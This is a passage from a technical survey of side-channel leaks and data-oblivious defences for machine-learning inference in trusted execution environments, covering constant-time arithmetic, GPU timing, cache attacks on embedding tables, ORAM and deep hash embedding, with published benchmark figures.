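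Running on a CPU instead of a graphics processor can slow inference much more than either. Privado, Umar and colleagues' models and TENNOR all run on CPUs. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter language model took 11.07 seconds per request in a confidential virtual machine on a CPU, compared with 0.41 seconds on an Nvidia H20 graphics processor in confidential mode.

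### Why conditional moves add so little

If the branching layers take a fraction f of the running time and the rewrite makes them c times slower, the model's total running time grows by a fraction f(c − 1). Convolutions, which were already oblivious, make up over 90% of the computation, so f is at most about 0.1. Doubling the time of the other layers would therefore add at most about 10% to the total.

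f is so small because a layer does many multiplications for each branch. A convolution with a 3 by 3 window over 256 channels needs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications for each output value, and ReLU then makes one comparison. Narrower layers do fewer multiplications per comparison. Most layers in ResNet-110 have between 16 and 64 channels, which gives 144 to 576 multiplications per comparison. This may be why its overhead from obliviousness was 1.3%, while that of most of the larger networks was well under 1%.

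Vector instructions can remove even this small overhead. A 512-bit register holds sixteen 32-bit numbers, and one instruction compares all sixteen with zero and keeps the larger value in each position. Umar and colleagues wrote their secure ReLU this way. The code has no branches for the processor to mispredict, so it can be faster than the leaky version. Because the source code specifies the vector instructions, the protection also does not depend on which routine a framework selects.

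Argmax needs two conditional moves per score, one for the best score so far and one for its position:

```
best = score[0];
id = 0;
for (i = 1; i < V; i++) {
    c = score[i] > best;
    best = cmov(c, score[i], best);
    id = cmov(c, i, id);
}
```

In the GPT-2 model that Umar and colleagues used, the vocabulary size `V` is 50,257 and each token's score is the sum of 1,024 products. The final layer therefore performs over 51 million multiplications, and many layers run before it, while argmax makes only 50,256 comparisons. This explains how a complete oblivious scan for every generated token can add less than 0.4% to the generation time.

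That measurement covers greedy generation, which always takes the highest-scoring token. A service that samples tokens at random, weighted by probability, usually adds up the probabilities until the sum passes a random number, then stops. The stopping point reveals the token. An oblivious version would continue to the end of the vocabulary and use conditional moves to keep the first position where the sum passed the random number. This would take about as many steps as argmax.

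### What general-purpose protection costs

A developer could instead protect the whole program with a tool that is not specific to neural networks. *OBFUSCURO* (Ahmad, Joe and colleagues, 2019) describes such a tool for SGX. It cuts a program into blocks of code no larger than a 64-byte cache line, each with exactly one data access, and stores both code and data in Path ORAM. To run a block, the program copies it from the ORAM to a fixed place in memory and executes it there. An observer sees the same sequence of steps whichever block runs. To hide its running time, the program also executes dummy blocks until it has run a preset number of blocks.

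A set of simple programs ran 83 times slower on average. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that keeping the ORAM's stash in vector registers would reduce the slowdown to 51 times. Each block took on the order of 20,000 processor cycles, nearly all spent fetching data from the ORAM.

Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues (2025) showed in *OBELIX* that this was still not enough, because an operator who counts the instructions in each block with a tool such as SGX-Step can tell the blocks apart. Their tool gives all blocks the same pattern of instructions. It slowed a small matrix multiplication from 0.053 microseconds to between 35 and 38 microseconds, a factor of 660 to 720 depending on the level of protection.

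Matrix multiplication was already oblivious, so nearly all of this extra work is wasted if the only aim is to hide its input. However, the general-purpose tools also hide which program is running, which Privado treats as public, so their overhead is not entirely comparable with Privado's 1%. The factor of about 700 also can't be used to predict the slowdown of a full network, because the test was tiny and larger programs in the same evaluation slowed down much more, with RSA running over 44,000 times slower.

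Tailored designs also have an advantage when memory addresses depend on the data. In a comparison by Qu and colleagues, TENNOR processed each batch 13 to 470 times faster than an existing sparse training system that stored its neurons in Path ORAM. Some of the speedup came from parallelism, since TENNOR used 8 to 44 threads and the ORAM version used only one. Even the fastest run on the largest dataset took 26 minutes for a batch of 32 examples. The low overhead of obliviousness in Privado therefore depends on the layers being dense.

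### How far the evidence goes

Privado removes input-dependent memory accesses, but its threat model excludes timing, so the conversion does not enforce the third constant-time rule.

Their check also does not prove obliviousness. The source analysis was best-effort and could miss branches, for instance in assembly code, and the logs could show only branches that some test image triggered. If a leaky branch runs for one input in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker can also choose inputs to trigger a rare case, as Spielman and colleagues did when they pushed values into the overflow case of an exponential function.

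Qu and colleagues prove that a simulator given only TENNOR's public parameters can produce a memory trace computationally indistinguishable from a real one. The proof covers the algorithm, and they make no claim about the whole compiled program. To keep the compiler from introducing new branches, they write the basic operations in assembly code and turn compiler optimisation off. Turning optimisation off would be a poor general rule, because ReLU written as an ordinary `if` leaked in Spielman and colleagues' tests precisely when optimisation was off. A convincing case that a program is data-oblivious would combine a proof about the algorithm with an analysis of the machine code.

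Conditional moves can also leak through encrypted memory. Wichelmann and colleagues explain that some TEEs encrypt deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext. AMD's SEV, as they describe it, also lets the hypervisor read that ciphertext. An oblivious ReLU that overwrites its input would then leak the same bit as the branch it replaced, because the ciphertext stays the same if `x` was positive and changes if a zero replaces a negative number. SGX prevents software from reading the ciphertext, so Privado's setting is safe from this attack. Elsewhere, the code could mask each value with fresh random bits before writing it, which adds some overhead.

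Grover and colleagues tested only image classifiers, the largest of which had 61 million parameters. The evidence for language models comes mainly from Umar and colleagues' analysis of the layers and their tests of GPT-2, which has 355 million parameters. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, notes that nobody has systematically studied side channels from attention patterns or from the cache of earlier tokens inside TEEs. Based on their arithmetic, the dense layers of a large language model should need as little overhead to protect as those of an image classifier, but no published trace comparison on the scale of Privado's has confirmed this.

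## Does code without secret-dependent branches run in constant time on real hardware?

Code without secret-dependent branches does not always run in constant time. Some processors finish an instruction sooner for some values than for others, so two runs of a program can execute the same instructions at the same addresses and still take different amounts of time. Grover and colleagues' trace comparisons could not detect such differences because the traces recorded instructions and addresses but not durations. The compiler can also bring back a branch that the programmer removed.

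### Arithmetic on very small numbers

The largest known timing differences in ordinary CPU arithmetic come from numbers close to zero. A 32-bit floating-point number has full precision down to 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. Subnormal numbers extend the range down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ with less precision, and many processors handle them much more slowly. *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2015) reports that an Intel Core i7 multiplied two normal numbers in 4 cycles but took over 200 if one of them was subnormal. Multiplication also slows down when two normal numbers have a subnormal product.

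They used this to read pixels from other websites in Firefox. Their malicious page displayed the target site in a frame, enlarged one of its pixels, and applied an image filter that multiplied the pixel's value by 10⁻⁴². A white pixel produced thousands of slow subnormal products, while a black one produced zeros. The time Firefox took to draw the result revealed the colour, even though the filter had no data-dependent branch.

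The first layer of a neural network offers a similar opportunity, because it multiplies inputs that an attacker may control by weights that may be secret. *BlackJack* (2023) gives 124 cycles for a multiplication with a subnormal result on an x86 system and 10 for one with a normal result. The attacker varies an input x until the multiplication changes speed. At that point

|w·x| = 2⁻¹²⁶, so |w| = 2⁻¹²⁶ / |x|

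For a weight of 0.25, the change comes at x = 2⁻¹²⁴. There are about 2³¹ positive 32-bit numbers, so an attacker using binary search needs at most 31 steps per weight. The search works directly only for weights with magnitudes below 1, since x would otherwise have to be subnormal itself, but most weights are that small. It also requires timing a single multiplication within a layer. Many current processors multiply and add in one instruction, which should hide a subnormal product whenever the running total is of normal size.

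Subnormals can also arise from a user's text without any attacker. Attention's softmax subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, so a 32-bit result is subnormal if its score is about 87 to 103 below the largest. In 16-bit half precision the range is about 10 to 17 below, where scores should fall much more often. Whether this slows the computation depends on the chip. *Manifest for RISC-V Constant Time Floating-Point Operations* (FPRox, 2026) describes full-speed handling of subnormals as increasingly common.

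The usual remedy is to turn on two processor flags. Flush-to-zero replaces subnormal results with zero, and denormals-are-zero does the same for subnormal inputs. With both on, the slowdown disappeared on every processor that Andrysco and colleagues tested, although no manufacturer guaranteed this. A neural network that uses 32-bit arithmetic loses almost no accuracy, because a number with magnitude below 10⁻³⁸ rarely affects a sum.

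The flags do not make all floating-point arithmetic constant-time. Some Intel processors divide zero slightly faster than other numbers. Kohlbrenner and Shacham, in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels* (2017), found further groups of fast and slow values, which differed between processors. Even ordinary values leak on very simple chips such as the ATmega328P microcontroller, where *Leaky Nets* (2021) found that the time for a floating-point multiplication depended on the digits of both numbers.

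Programmers can avoid floating-point hardware by imitating it with integer instructions, but PQShield's *Falcon without floating-point* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 20 times when this is done in constant time. That would be far too slow for a large model. Storing weights and activations as small integers is more practical, and many services already do this to save memory.

### What Intel and Arm guarantee

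For many years, programmers had to rely on scattered documentation and their own measurements to learn which instructions took constant time, and neither covered future processors. Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) introduced a processor mode called DOIT, in which listed instructions take the same number of cycles for all data values. Arm has an equivalent setting called DIT. RISC-V, an open processor design, has two extensions, Zkt and Zvkt, whose guarantees always apply.

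On many existing chips the setting changes little. According to a comment on the Go programming language's issue tracker, Arm's Neoverse V1 shows no data-dependent timing in the covered instructions whether DIT is on or off. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues interpret Intel's mode mainly as protection against future optimisations. But without the setting, programmers have no assurance of data-independent timing. Arm's register description, *DIT, Data Independent Timing* (2026), makes no statement about the timing of any instruction when the bit is off.

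Intel's mode is always on inside an SGX enclave. In a TDX virtual machine, the guest operating system can turn it on, which suits confidential inference because the customer controls that operating system.

The bigger problem for neural networks is that the guarantees mostly leave out floating-point arithmetic. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (Gu and Shacham, 2023) notes that Arm's list omits it entirely. In the mailing-list thread *Query on progress of FN-DSA* (2025), Markku-Juhani Saarinen, who chairs RISC-V's cryptography group but was writing in a personal capacity, said that the RISC-V vector extensions exclude it too and that other architectures generally give no such guarantee. Taylor Campbell replied that real processors already tend to add and multiply normal numbers in constant time. Current chips therefore probably take constant time on the numbers that dominate inference,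 but future chips could differ without violating any guarantee.

Dizani and colleagues found that Intel's matrix unit runs faster on zeros. Intel's guidance lists instructions whose timing does not depend on their data, and allows the timing of any other instruction to vary. Code that puts secret activations through the matrix unit would therefore need an explicit guarantee that the unit's timing does not depend on its data.

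On many Intel processors from Skylake to Alder Lake, some vector instructions, including integer ones, can take up to one cycle longer for certain data values, even in DOIT mode. One of them is PMADDUBSW, which multiplies 8-bit integers and adds neighbouring products, a basic step in networks that use 8-bit weights. Intel considers the delay too small to observe in common practice, but says that loading the value 0x1FBF into the MXCSR control register prevents it. That value also turns off the flush-to-zero and denormals-are-zero flags, which are held in the same register. A program that needs those flags on for its floating-point layers would therefore have to change the register each time it moves between those layers and 8-bit ones, if it followed Intel's advice exactly.

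The guarantees can also change or have gaps. Arm has repeatedly removed instructions from its list since 2020, so code that once met the rules may no longer do so. Gu and Shacham point out that Arm requires an instruction's timing to be independent of the values in the registers it uses, but not of those in other registers, which may also hold secrets. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) used formal proof instead of measurement to check Ibex, a small open-source processor with its own timing mode. It found three cases of data-dependent timing with the mode off. Turning the mode on fixed all but one, which involved misaligned memory accesses. According to *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026), how to state precisely what the Intel, Arm and RISC-V guarantees mean is an open research question.

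### Prefetchers that react to data

A prefetcher loads memory into the cache before the program accesses it. Ordinary prefetchers predict from the addresses a program has already used, which don't depend on secrets in data-oblivious code. Some newer processors also have data memory-dependent prefetchers, which examine the values stored in memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher may load whatever is at that address, and another program can then use a cache attack to detect what was loaded. *SplittingSecrets* (Sharma, Grossman and Kohlbrenner, 2026) lists Apple's A and M series and Intel's processors from the 13th generation onwards as having these prefetchers.

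GoFetch (2024) is the best-known attack on such a prefetcher. In such attacks, the attacker sends the victim chosen ciphertexts that make its constant-time code store a value that looks like an address for only one value of a certain key bit. The prefetcher reacts only when the stored value looks like an address. The program never uses the value as an address, so it follows the constant-time rules, yet Sharma and colleagues report that such attacks have recovered keys for RSA, Diffie–Hellman and the newer ML-KEM.

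Intel's DOIT mode turns this prefetcher off. Arm does not specify whether DIT should do so, and setting the DIT bit turns the prefetcher off on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2. Sharma and colleagues offer a compiler that needs neither setting. It splits each secret into 32-bit pieces and stores each piece in a 64-bit word behind a prefix that cannot begin a valid address. This doubles the memory the secrets occupy.

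A neural network would probably be a harder target than a cryptographic key. The attacker would need to make an activation look like a chosen address after the network mixes the input with thousands of other numbers. Token IDs are easier to control, but they are small integers, so they would look like the lowest addresses, where programs usually keep nothing.

### Compilers that restore branches

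C has no operator for a conditional move, so programmers often build one from bit operations. If `c` is 0 or 1 and the other variables are integers, this line sets `r` to `a` when `c` is 1 and to `b` otherwise:

```
r = b ^ ((a ^ b) & -c);
```

The source contains no branch, but a compiler may still translate the line into a jump if it estimates that a jump would be more efficient. The translation is correct with or without the jump, because the language defines only the result. Mainstream languages also have no concept of secret data, as Arranz-Olmos and colleagues point out, so a programmer cannot tell the compiler which values to protect.

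Source code also doesn't show whether arithmetic will run in constant time. A compiler may replace `x / 16` with a constant-time shift, or it may leave it as a division, which takes variable time on many processors. In the KyberSlash attack, the compiler had left in place a division of a secret number in the reference code for the encryption scheme Kyber, which let attackers recover private keys.

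Arranz-Olmos and colleagues extended Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, to prevent this. The programmer labels each input as secret or public, and a checker rejects the program if a secret reaches a branch, a memory address or an instruction outside Intel's DOIT list. They applied it to 44 implementations that already avoided secret-dependent branches and addresses, and 25 needed changes. Most of the slowdown came from replacing instructions that rotate bits. One version of the ChaCha20 cipher became about 66% slower, while a version built from vector instructions did not slow down measurably.

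The vector result is encouraging for neural networks, whose most compute-intensive code also uses vector instructions. However, rewriting a deep learning framework in a language like Jasmin would take much more work than rewriting a cipher. For now, developers have to inspect the compiled code of the sensitive routines after every compiler update.

### Threads and memory on GPUs

An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads normally execute the same instruction together. If a secret value sends some threads in a warp down one side of a branch and the rest down the other, the GPU runs both sides in turn. This is called thread divergence, and it makes the running time depend on whether all the threads in the warp took the same side.

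Divergence hides some information as well as revealing some. An observer who times one warp can distinguish at most three outcomes: every thread took the first side, every thread took the second, or the warp split. That is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, compared with up to 32 bits if the observer could see each thread's choice. Suppose that each thread takes the slow side with probability p, independently of the others. The warp then has to run the slow side with probability

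1 − (1 − p)³²

A GPU warp runs both sides of a branch when its threads take different sides. If each of its 32 threads takes the branch independently with probability p = 1/2, the warp will almost certainly run both sides, so a ReLU that branched on the sign of each number would take nearly the same time for every input. For p = 1%, the chance of running both sides is about 28%, and the time varies from warp to warp. Rare special cases therefore leak more through timing than common ones. GPU compilers usually avoid this problem for short branches by using a select instruction, the counterpart of CMOV.

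Code with many data-dependent branches also runs slowly on a GPU. When Lee and colleagues moved a tokenizer from the CPU to a GPU, divergence made it 631.7 times slower.

Memory coalescing is a second source of variation. When the threads of a warp read from memory, the GPU combines their requests into as few transactions as possible. If 32 threads read 32 neighbouring four-byte numbers, the data fits in a single 128-byte line, but if the addresses are scattered, the GPU may need to fetch 32 lines. For example, a table of 256 four-byte entries fills eight lines. If each thread looks up a secret index in that table, the warp touches between one and eight lines, and the number of lines reveals up to three bits about the indices.

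Dense layers avoid this because their addresses follow a fixed pattern. An embedding lookup is also less exposed to coalescing than the small table, because its rows are long and neighbouring threads typically read neighbouring parts of the same row, so every token needs the same number of transactions. The row's address still depends on the token, and a repeated token's row may load faster because it is already in the cache.

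### Skipped zeros, power and clock speed

Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero. As in software, this exposes the user's input only if the skipped zeros are activations, because the accelerator then finishes sooner when ReLU has set more of them to zero. Nvidia's structured sparsity avoids the problem because it skips two of every four weights, in positions the model's owner chooses before inference starts.

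Even hardware that performs every multiplication can take a different amount of time, because the values affect how much power it uses. To a first approximation, a chip's switching power is

P = α·C·V²·f

where α is the share of its circuits that switch in each cycle, C is their capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Multiplying zeros switches few circuits, while multiplying random numbers switches many. Once a chip reaches its power limit, it has to lower V or f. At a fixed voltage, data that reduced α by 10% would allow a clock about 11% faster.

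Arranz-Olmos and colleagues note that this effect can make a CPU program's running time depend on secrets even when its cycle count does not. Intel states in its DOIT guidance that it does not guarantee resistance to power, thermal or frequency side channels. The same physics applies to data-centre GPUs, which can reach their power limits during large matrix multiplications.

Differences between real prompts probably affect running time much less than the difference between zeros and random numbers does. The GPU also sets its clock speed according to the power used by everything it is running, which combines the effects of all the tokens in a batch. An observer is therefore more likely to learn something coarse, such as whether the activations were unusually sparse, than to identify a word. Running the chip at a fixed clock speed that keeps its power use well below the limit should help,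 though it would slow inference. Padding the number of operations would not help.

### Can anyone observe memory inside a GPU?

A data-centre GPU keeps model weights and activations in high-bandwidth memory, which is wired to the processor inside a single package. The wires to a CPU's memory modules, by contrast, run across the circuit board, where an attacker can attach a probe. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the GPU's high-bandwidth memory and L2 cache as trusted, and assume that the host cannot observe which addresses the GPU accesses. Confidential-GPU designs rely heavily on this assumption. If it holds, the model can run on the GPU without oblivious lookups, and only the code on the CPU needs to hide which addresses it accesses.

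The package does not protect against another program on the same GPU. Researchers have carried out cache attacks between programs sharing a GPU. A confidential virtual machine normally avoids this by taking the entire GPU, but that wastes capacity when the model is small. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides the GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own processors, memory and share of the L2 cache. Nvidia's documentation lists MIG among the official configurations for confidential computing.

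*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested this separation between instances on H100 and H200 GPUs. The study confirmed that one instance cannot push another's data out of the cache, so the classic cache attack fails. But memory barriers, which force earlier memory operations to finish before later ones, affected all instances. A barrier in one instance slowed a certain load instruction in another by an average of 0.7%.

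Launching a kernel, a function that runs on the GPU, triggers such a barrier. One inference with the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B launches about 19,000 kernels, so an attacker in another instance can follow the computation by timing its own loads. Gu and colleagues identified which of 20 language models was running from three-second recordings, with an average F1 score of 94.28%. The prefill and decode phases also looked different in the recordings. For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the duration of the decode phase revealed the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.

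The attack revealed when kernels started, not which memory they read, so these results do not overturn the assumption about addresses. Many designs also treat model architecture and reply length as public parameters, but the model's identity can be sensitive if a service chooses the model based on the prompt. The attack shows that separate cache partitions do not fully isolate timing. Data-oblivious code would not stop the attack, because an oblivious model still launches kernels.

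The victim in these tests processed a fixed number of requests at a time, such as one, which makes its timing pattern easier to detect than it would be on a busy server. Gu and colleagues also could not test MIG with confidential computing, because Nvidia had not yet released the driver that combines them. On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel did not trigger a barrier, and the side-channel attack did not work.

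### Chips with a fixed schedule

Groq's inference chips remove many sources of timing variation by design. The compiler sets the cycle on which each instruction runs and each piece of data moves, and the chip has no caches or branch predictors that could disturb this schedule. A compiled program therefore takes the same number of cycles for every input of the same shape, whether the activations are zeros, subnormals or ordinary numbers.

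This fixes the timing of one pass through the model, but not of a whole request, because the number of passes depends on the length of the reply and the tokenizer runs on an ordinary CPU. If the service has compiled separate programs for short and long prompts, its choice of program reveals the prompt's approximate length. Power use can also vary even when the number of cycles is fixed, so someone who can measure the chip's power may still learn about the data.

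### Tools that look for leaks

Tools such as DATA and Microwalk automate the trace comparison that Grover and colleagues performed on their image classifiers, and report the instruction responsible for each difference. If the program uses random numbers, the tool must test statistically whether the differences depend on the secret. For machine-learning libraries, the main published instruction-level findings are the data-dependent branches and memory accesses that Spielman and colleagues listed, such as those in PyTorch's sigmoid. On a GPU, a comparable tool must record the branches and addresses of thousands of threads and work out how they combine into warps and memory transactions.

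Trace comparison cannot detect variable instruction timing. For that, a tool called dudect runs the program repeatedly on two groups of inputs, such as zeros and random values, and tests whether the average times differ. Its test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average time in each group, s² the variance and n the number of runs. A large t means that chance is an unlikely explanation. If a real difference exists, t grows with the square root of the number of runs, so even a tiny leak eventually shows up.

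Gu and Shacham used dudect to test the fixed-point mathematics library that Andrysco and colleagues had written to avoid floating-point leaks. Other researchers had formally verified the library as constant-time, but on an Arm Cortex-A53, a processor core common in phones, its sine function produced a t-statistic of 773 after 2.7 million measurements. By dudect's estimate, about 113 measurements would have been enough to reveal the timing difference. The verification had covered the compiler's intermediate code and assumed that 64-bit multiplication takes constant time. On this core, multiplication takes one cycle longer when both numbers are wider than 32 bits, which Arm's manual does not mention.

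Tests can detect timing that depends on the inputs, but they cannot rule it out. A single 64-bit multiplication has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to try, and a neural network has vastly more possible inputs.

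## How can a model look up an embedding without revealing which one?

An embedding table holds one learned vector for each possible value of a discrete input, such as a token in a language model or a user's city in a recommendation model. To process token 1,234, ordinary code reads row 1,234. An observer who sees the address the program reads and knows where the table starts can subtract the starting address and divide by the row length to get the token ID.

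The shorter a row is, the more precisely the operator has to track memory accesses to identify it. In GPT-2 medium, each row holds 1,024 four-byte numbers, or 4,096 bytes, which is the size of a memory page. Page faults alone can therefore identify the token. Recommendation models typically have rows of 16 to 64 numbers, so a page holds 16 to 64 rows and the operator also needs a cache attack to tell them apart. Even a tiny table can expose private information. Umar and colleagues give the example of a Taobao advertising dataset whose gender table has one row for male and one for female.

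### Reading the index from the cache

Umar and colleagues recovered a table index from an SGX enclave on an Intel server processor. The table had 256 rows of 64 numbers. The attacker ran on a different core from the enclave but shared its last-level cache. Posing as a customer, the attacker submitted known indices and worked out which of their own memory addresses compete with each row for space in the cache. They then loaded those addresses, let the victim run, and timed a second access to each address. Access was slower for the addresses that compete with the row the victim had read.

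The test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the table's physical address and the moment the lookup began. Umar and colleagues also checked only 25 cache sets and averaged ten measurements for each. But it is realistic to assume the attacker knows the physical address, because a malicious operating system can find it.

Gao and colleagues attacked language models running on a user's own computer, using a spy program that needed no special privileges. The program opened the same model file as the victim, so the two shared one copy in memory. It repeatedly flushed rows of the embedding table from the cache and timed how long each took to read again. A fast read meant that the model had just used that row. The model also looks up each token it generates before producing the next one, so the attack exposed replies as well as prompts. For llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally,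 the recovered replies were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, measured by edit distance. The recovered prompts were only 82.7% similar, because prefill looks up many tokens at almost the same time, which makes their order hard to observe.

Nine of the ten frameworks that Gao and colleagues tested still leaked when a GPU ran the rest of the model, because they left the embedding lookup on the CPU. The attack failed only on Hugging Face Transformers, which did the lookup on the GPU. Moving the embedding table to the GPU is the simplest remedy for a language model, provided that the host cannot observe addresses inside the GPU. But recommendation models often have tables too large for GPU memory.

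### A lookup is a multiplication that skips zeros

Mathematically, a lookup is a matrix multiplication. Let W be a table with n rows of d numbers, and let b be a one-hot vector for token t, which has a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. Then

eⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢWᵢⱼ = Wₜⱼ

because every term except i = t is zero. For example, if the rows are (5, 2), (7, 1) and (4, 9) and the program wants the second, it can compute

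0·(5, 2) + 1·(7, 1) + 0·(4, 9) = (7, 1)

An ordinary lookup skips the zero terms. Skipping zeros saves work but reveals where they are. A full multiplication hides t by reading every row in a fixed order, unless the library detects the zeros and skips them.

A linear scan compares i with t to get bᵢ, then computes the same sum using selection instead of multiplication. Umar and colleagues wrote their scan with AVX-512 instructions, which handle 16 numbers at a time. The code turns the comparison into a mask, which a blend instruction uses to choose between the table's numbers and those already in the output. For GPT-2 medium, each lookup processes 50,257 × 1,024 ≈ 51.5 million numbers.

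Cryptographic systems use the multiplication form because a computer cannot use an encrypted index as an address. *HE-LRM* (2025), which runs recommendation models on encrypted data, does all its embedding lookups as one matrix–vector product. The product took 9 ms on a GPU after the system compressed the tables about 700-fold.

### Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM

For GPT-2's vocabulary, Path ORAM moves only about 125 rows per lookup, while a scan reads all 50,257. But in a TEE, Path ORAM must be doubly oblivious, which makes its stash slow to process. To write a path back, it scans the entire stash once for each bucket. Umar and colleagues gave it a stash of 150 blocks, so a path of about 16 buckets requires some 2,400 block visits.

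Circuit ORAM reduces this work. It moves only the wanted block into the stash, uses metadata to plan which blocks to write back, then scans the stash once. It fetches two more paths for each access, but its stash needs only 10 blocks.

Umar and colleagues based both versions on ZeroTrace, an earlier ORAM library for SGX, and worked hard to make them fast. Keeping the whole tree inside the enclave cut Circuit ORAM's average lookup time by 60%, and further tuning cut the remaining time by 54%. They therefore compared hashing with a reasonably strong ORAM baseline.

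### Deep hash embedding

Deep hash embedding computes the vector from the token ID instead of looking it up. *Learning to Embed Categorical Features without Embedding Tables for Recommendation* (Kang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to save memory. On a CPU, a million embeddings took 76.1 seconds to compute and 3.4 seconds to look up, so there was little reason to use the method when memory was plentiful. Umar and colleagues saw that it also solves the side-channel problem.

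The first step applies k hash functions to the ID x:

yᵢ = ((aᵢx + bᵢ) mod pᵢ) mod m, for i = 1, …, k

Here aᵢ, bᵢ and pᵢ are fixed integers that differ between the functions, and m is one million. The second step scales each result to lie between −1 and 1:

zᵢ = 2yᵢ / (m − 1) − 1

The third step passes the vector z through several dense layers, whose output is the embedding. Training adjusts the weights of these layers but not the hash functions.

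For example, with m = 10 and two hash functions, (3x + 4) mod 11 and (5x + 2) mod 11, token 7 gives 3 and 4, which scale to −0.33 and −0.11. Token 8 gives 6 and 9, which scale to 0.33 and 1. Neighbouring IDs get unrelated codes, and the dense layers learn to turn each code into a useful vector. The program never uses the token ID to form an address, so it reads the same weights in the same order for every token.

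| Method | Computation per lookup | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scan | O(n) | O(n) |
| Tree ORAM | O(log² n) | O(n) |
| Deep hash embedding | O(k²) | O(k²) |

The k² comes from the dense layers, whose width grows in proportion to k. For GPT-2 medium, Umar and colleagues used k = 2,048 and four layers, which have

3 × 2,048² + 2,048 × 1,024 ≈ 14.7 million weights

Each embedding therefore needs 14.7 million multiplications, compared with 51.5 million for multiplying a one-hot vector by the table.

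### The cost for GPT-2

Umar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium in an SGX enclave with 16 threads and a 256-token prompt. The table gives times in milliseconds for one request at a time and for 12 together.

| Method | Prefill, 1 request | Decode per token, 1 request | Prefill, 12 requests | Decode per step, 12 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected lookup | 183.7 | 37.2 | 3,114.4 | 117.6 |
| Linear scan | 534.7 | 57.1 | 7,982.0 | 139.6 |
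| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 | 41,204.9 | 268.7 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 | 3,980.2 | 126.9 |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 | 38.9 | 3,242.5 | 118.9 |

For a single request, hashing added 3.4% to prefill and Circuit ORAM added 37%, but Circuit ORAM was slightly faster in decode. Because decode takes up most of the total time, the figures for a request with 128 decode steps add up to about 5.2 seconds with either method, compared with 4.9 seconds unprotected. The user would notice the difference between the two methods mainly in the time to first token.

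Subtracting the unprotected time and dividing by the number of tokens gives the approximate extra cost of each lookup for a single request:

| Method | One token at a time (decode) | 256 tokens together (prefill) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scan | 19.9 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Path ORAM | 14.3 ms | 12.4 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 1.4 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Deep hash embedding | 1.7 ms | 0.025 ms |

Hashing gains most from a large batch, because the processor can load each weight once and use it for all 256 tokens. The linear scan became about 15 times faster per token, close to the number of threads, as one would expect if each thread scanned for a different token. An ORAM must finish one lookup before it starts the next, because every access rearranges the tree. Circuit ORAM still became faster per token in prefill, perhaps because the top of the tree stayed in the cache between lookups.

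Hashing slightly changes the model's output, whereas a scan or an ORAM returns the original row. After fine-tuning on the same text, the model with hashing had a perplexity of 15.0, and the model with an embedding table had 14.6. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune the entire model because adjusting only the embedding layers did not work well enough. A service that cannot retrain its model would have to use Circuit ORAM or a scan.

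Hashing also needs less memory than ORAM. It added 56 MB to a 1,353.5 MB model, while the ORAM version of the table took 513.6 MB.

### Recommendation models

A recommendation model predicts, for instance, whether a user will click on an advertisement. It may look up rows in tens or hundreds of tables, some with tens of millions of rows. Umar and colleagues tested models for two public datasets from the advertising company Criteo, called Kaggle and Terabyte, each with 26 tables. These times are in milliseconds for a batch of 32 requests on one thread.

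| Method | Kaggle | Terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected lookup | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| Linear scan | 7,970.6 | 44,996.4 |
| Path ORAM | 323.1 | 761.9 |
| Circuit ORAM | 23.9 | 39.9 |
| Deep hash embedding, sized to each table | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| Hashing for large tables, scan for small ones | 11.9 | 17.5 |

The combination in the last row was the fastest protected method and matched the accuracy of ordinary tables, but Umar and colleagues still reported a slowdown of 7.5 times for Kaggle and 8.8 times for Terabyte. The slowdown is so much larger here because the rest of the model is small. Full-sized hash networks for every table would hold about 90% of the Terabyte model's weights, compared with about 4% for the hash network in GPT-2 medium. The protected recommendation models may still be fast enough, since companies' limits on response time can reach hundreds of milliseconds.

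The combination works because a scan takes longer as the table grows, while a hash network of fixed size takes the same time for any table. With rows of 64 numbers, a batch of 32 and one thread, a full-sized hash network became faster than the scan at about 3,300 rows. Larger batches lowered that threshold because the hash network reuses its weights. More threads raised it because several scans can share the parts of the table already in the cache. The choice of method depends only on the table size, batch size and number of threads, so it reveals nothing about a user.

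A service can train one model with hashing throughout, run each small hash network on every possible input, and store the results as a table to scan. It then does not need to train a separate model for each threshold.

The memory savings are much larger than for GPT-2. The Terabyte tables take 12 GB, or 40 GB as ORAM trees, while the whole model in the last row of the table needs 36 MB. Umar and colleagues also timed the embedding step for a larger set of 788 tables, modelled on data from Meta. Circuit ORAM took 1,347 ms and the combination 560 ms, compared with 52 ms without protection. A linear scan would have taken almost an hour. The researchers could not check accuracy on this dataset, so they assumed that hash networks of the size used for Terabyte would be accurate enough.

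### What the protection leaves out

Umar and colleagues leave the length of the text public and rely on the user's device to tokenize it. If the tokenizer runs on the server instead, as Lee and colleagues assume, the operator can reconstruct the prompt from the tokenizer's table lookups, so protecting only the embedding step does not hide the prompt.

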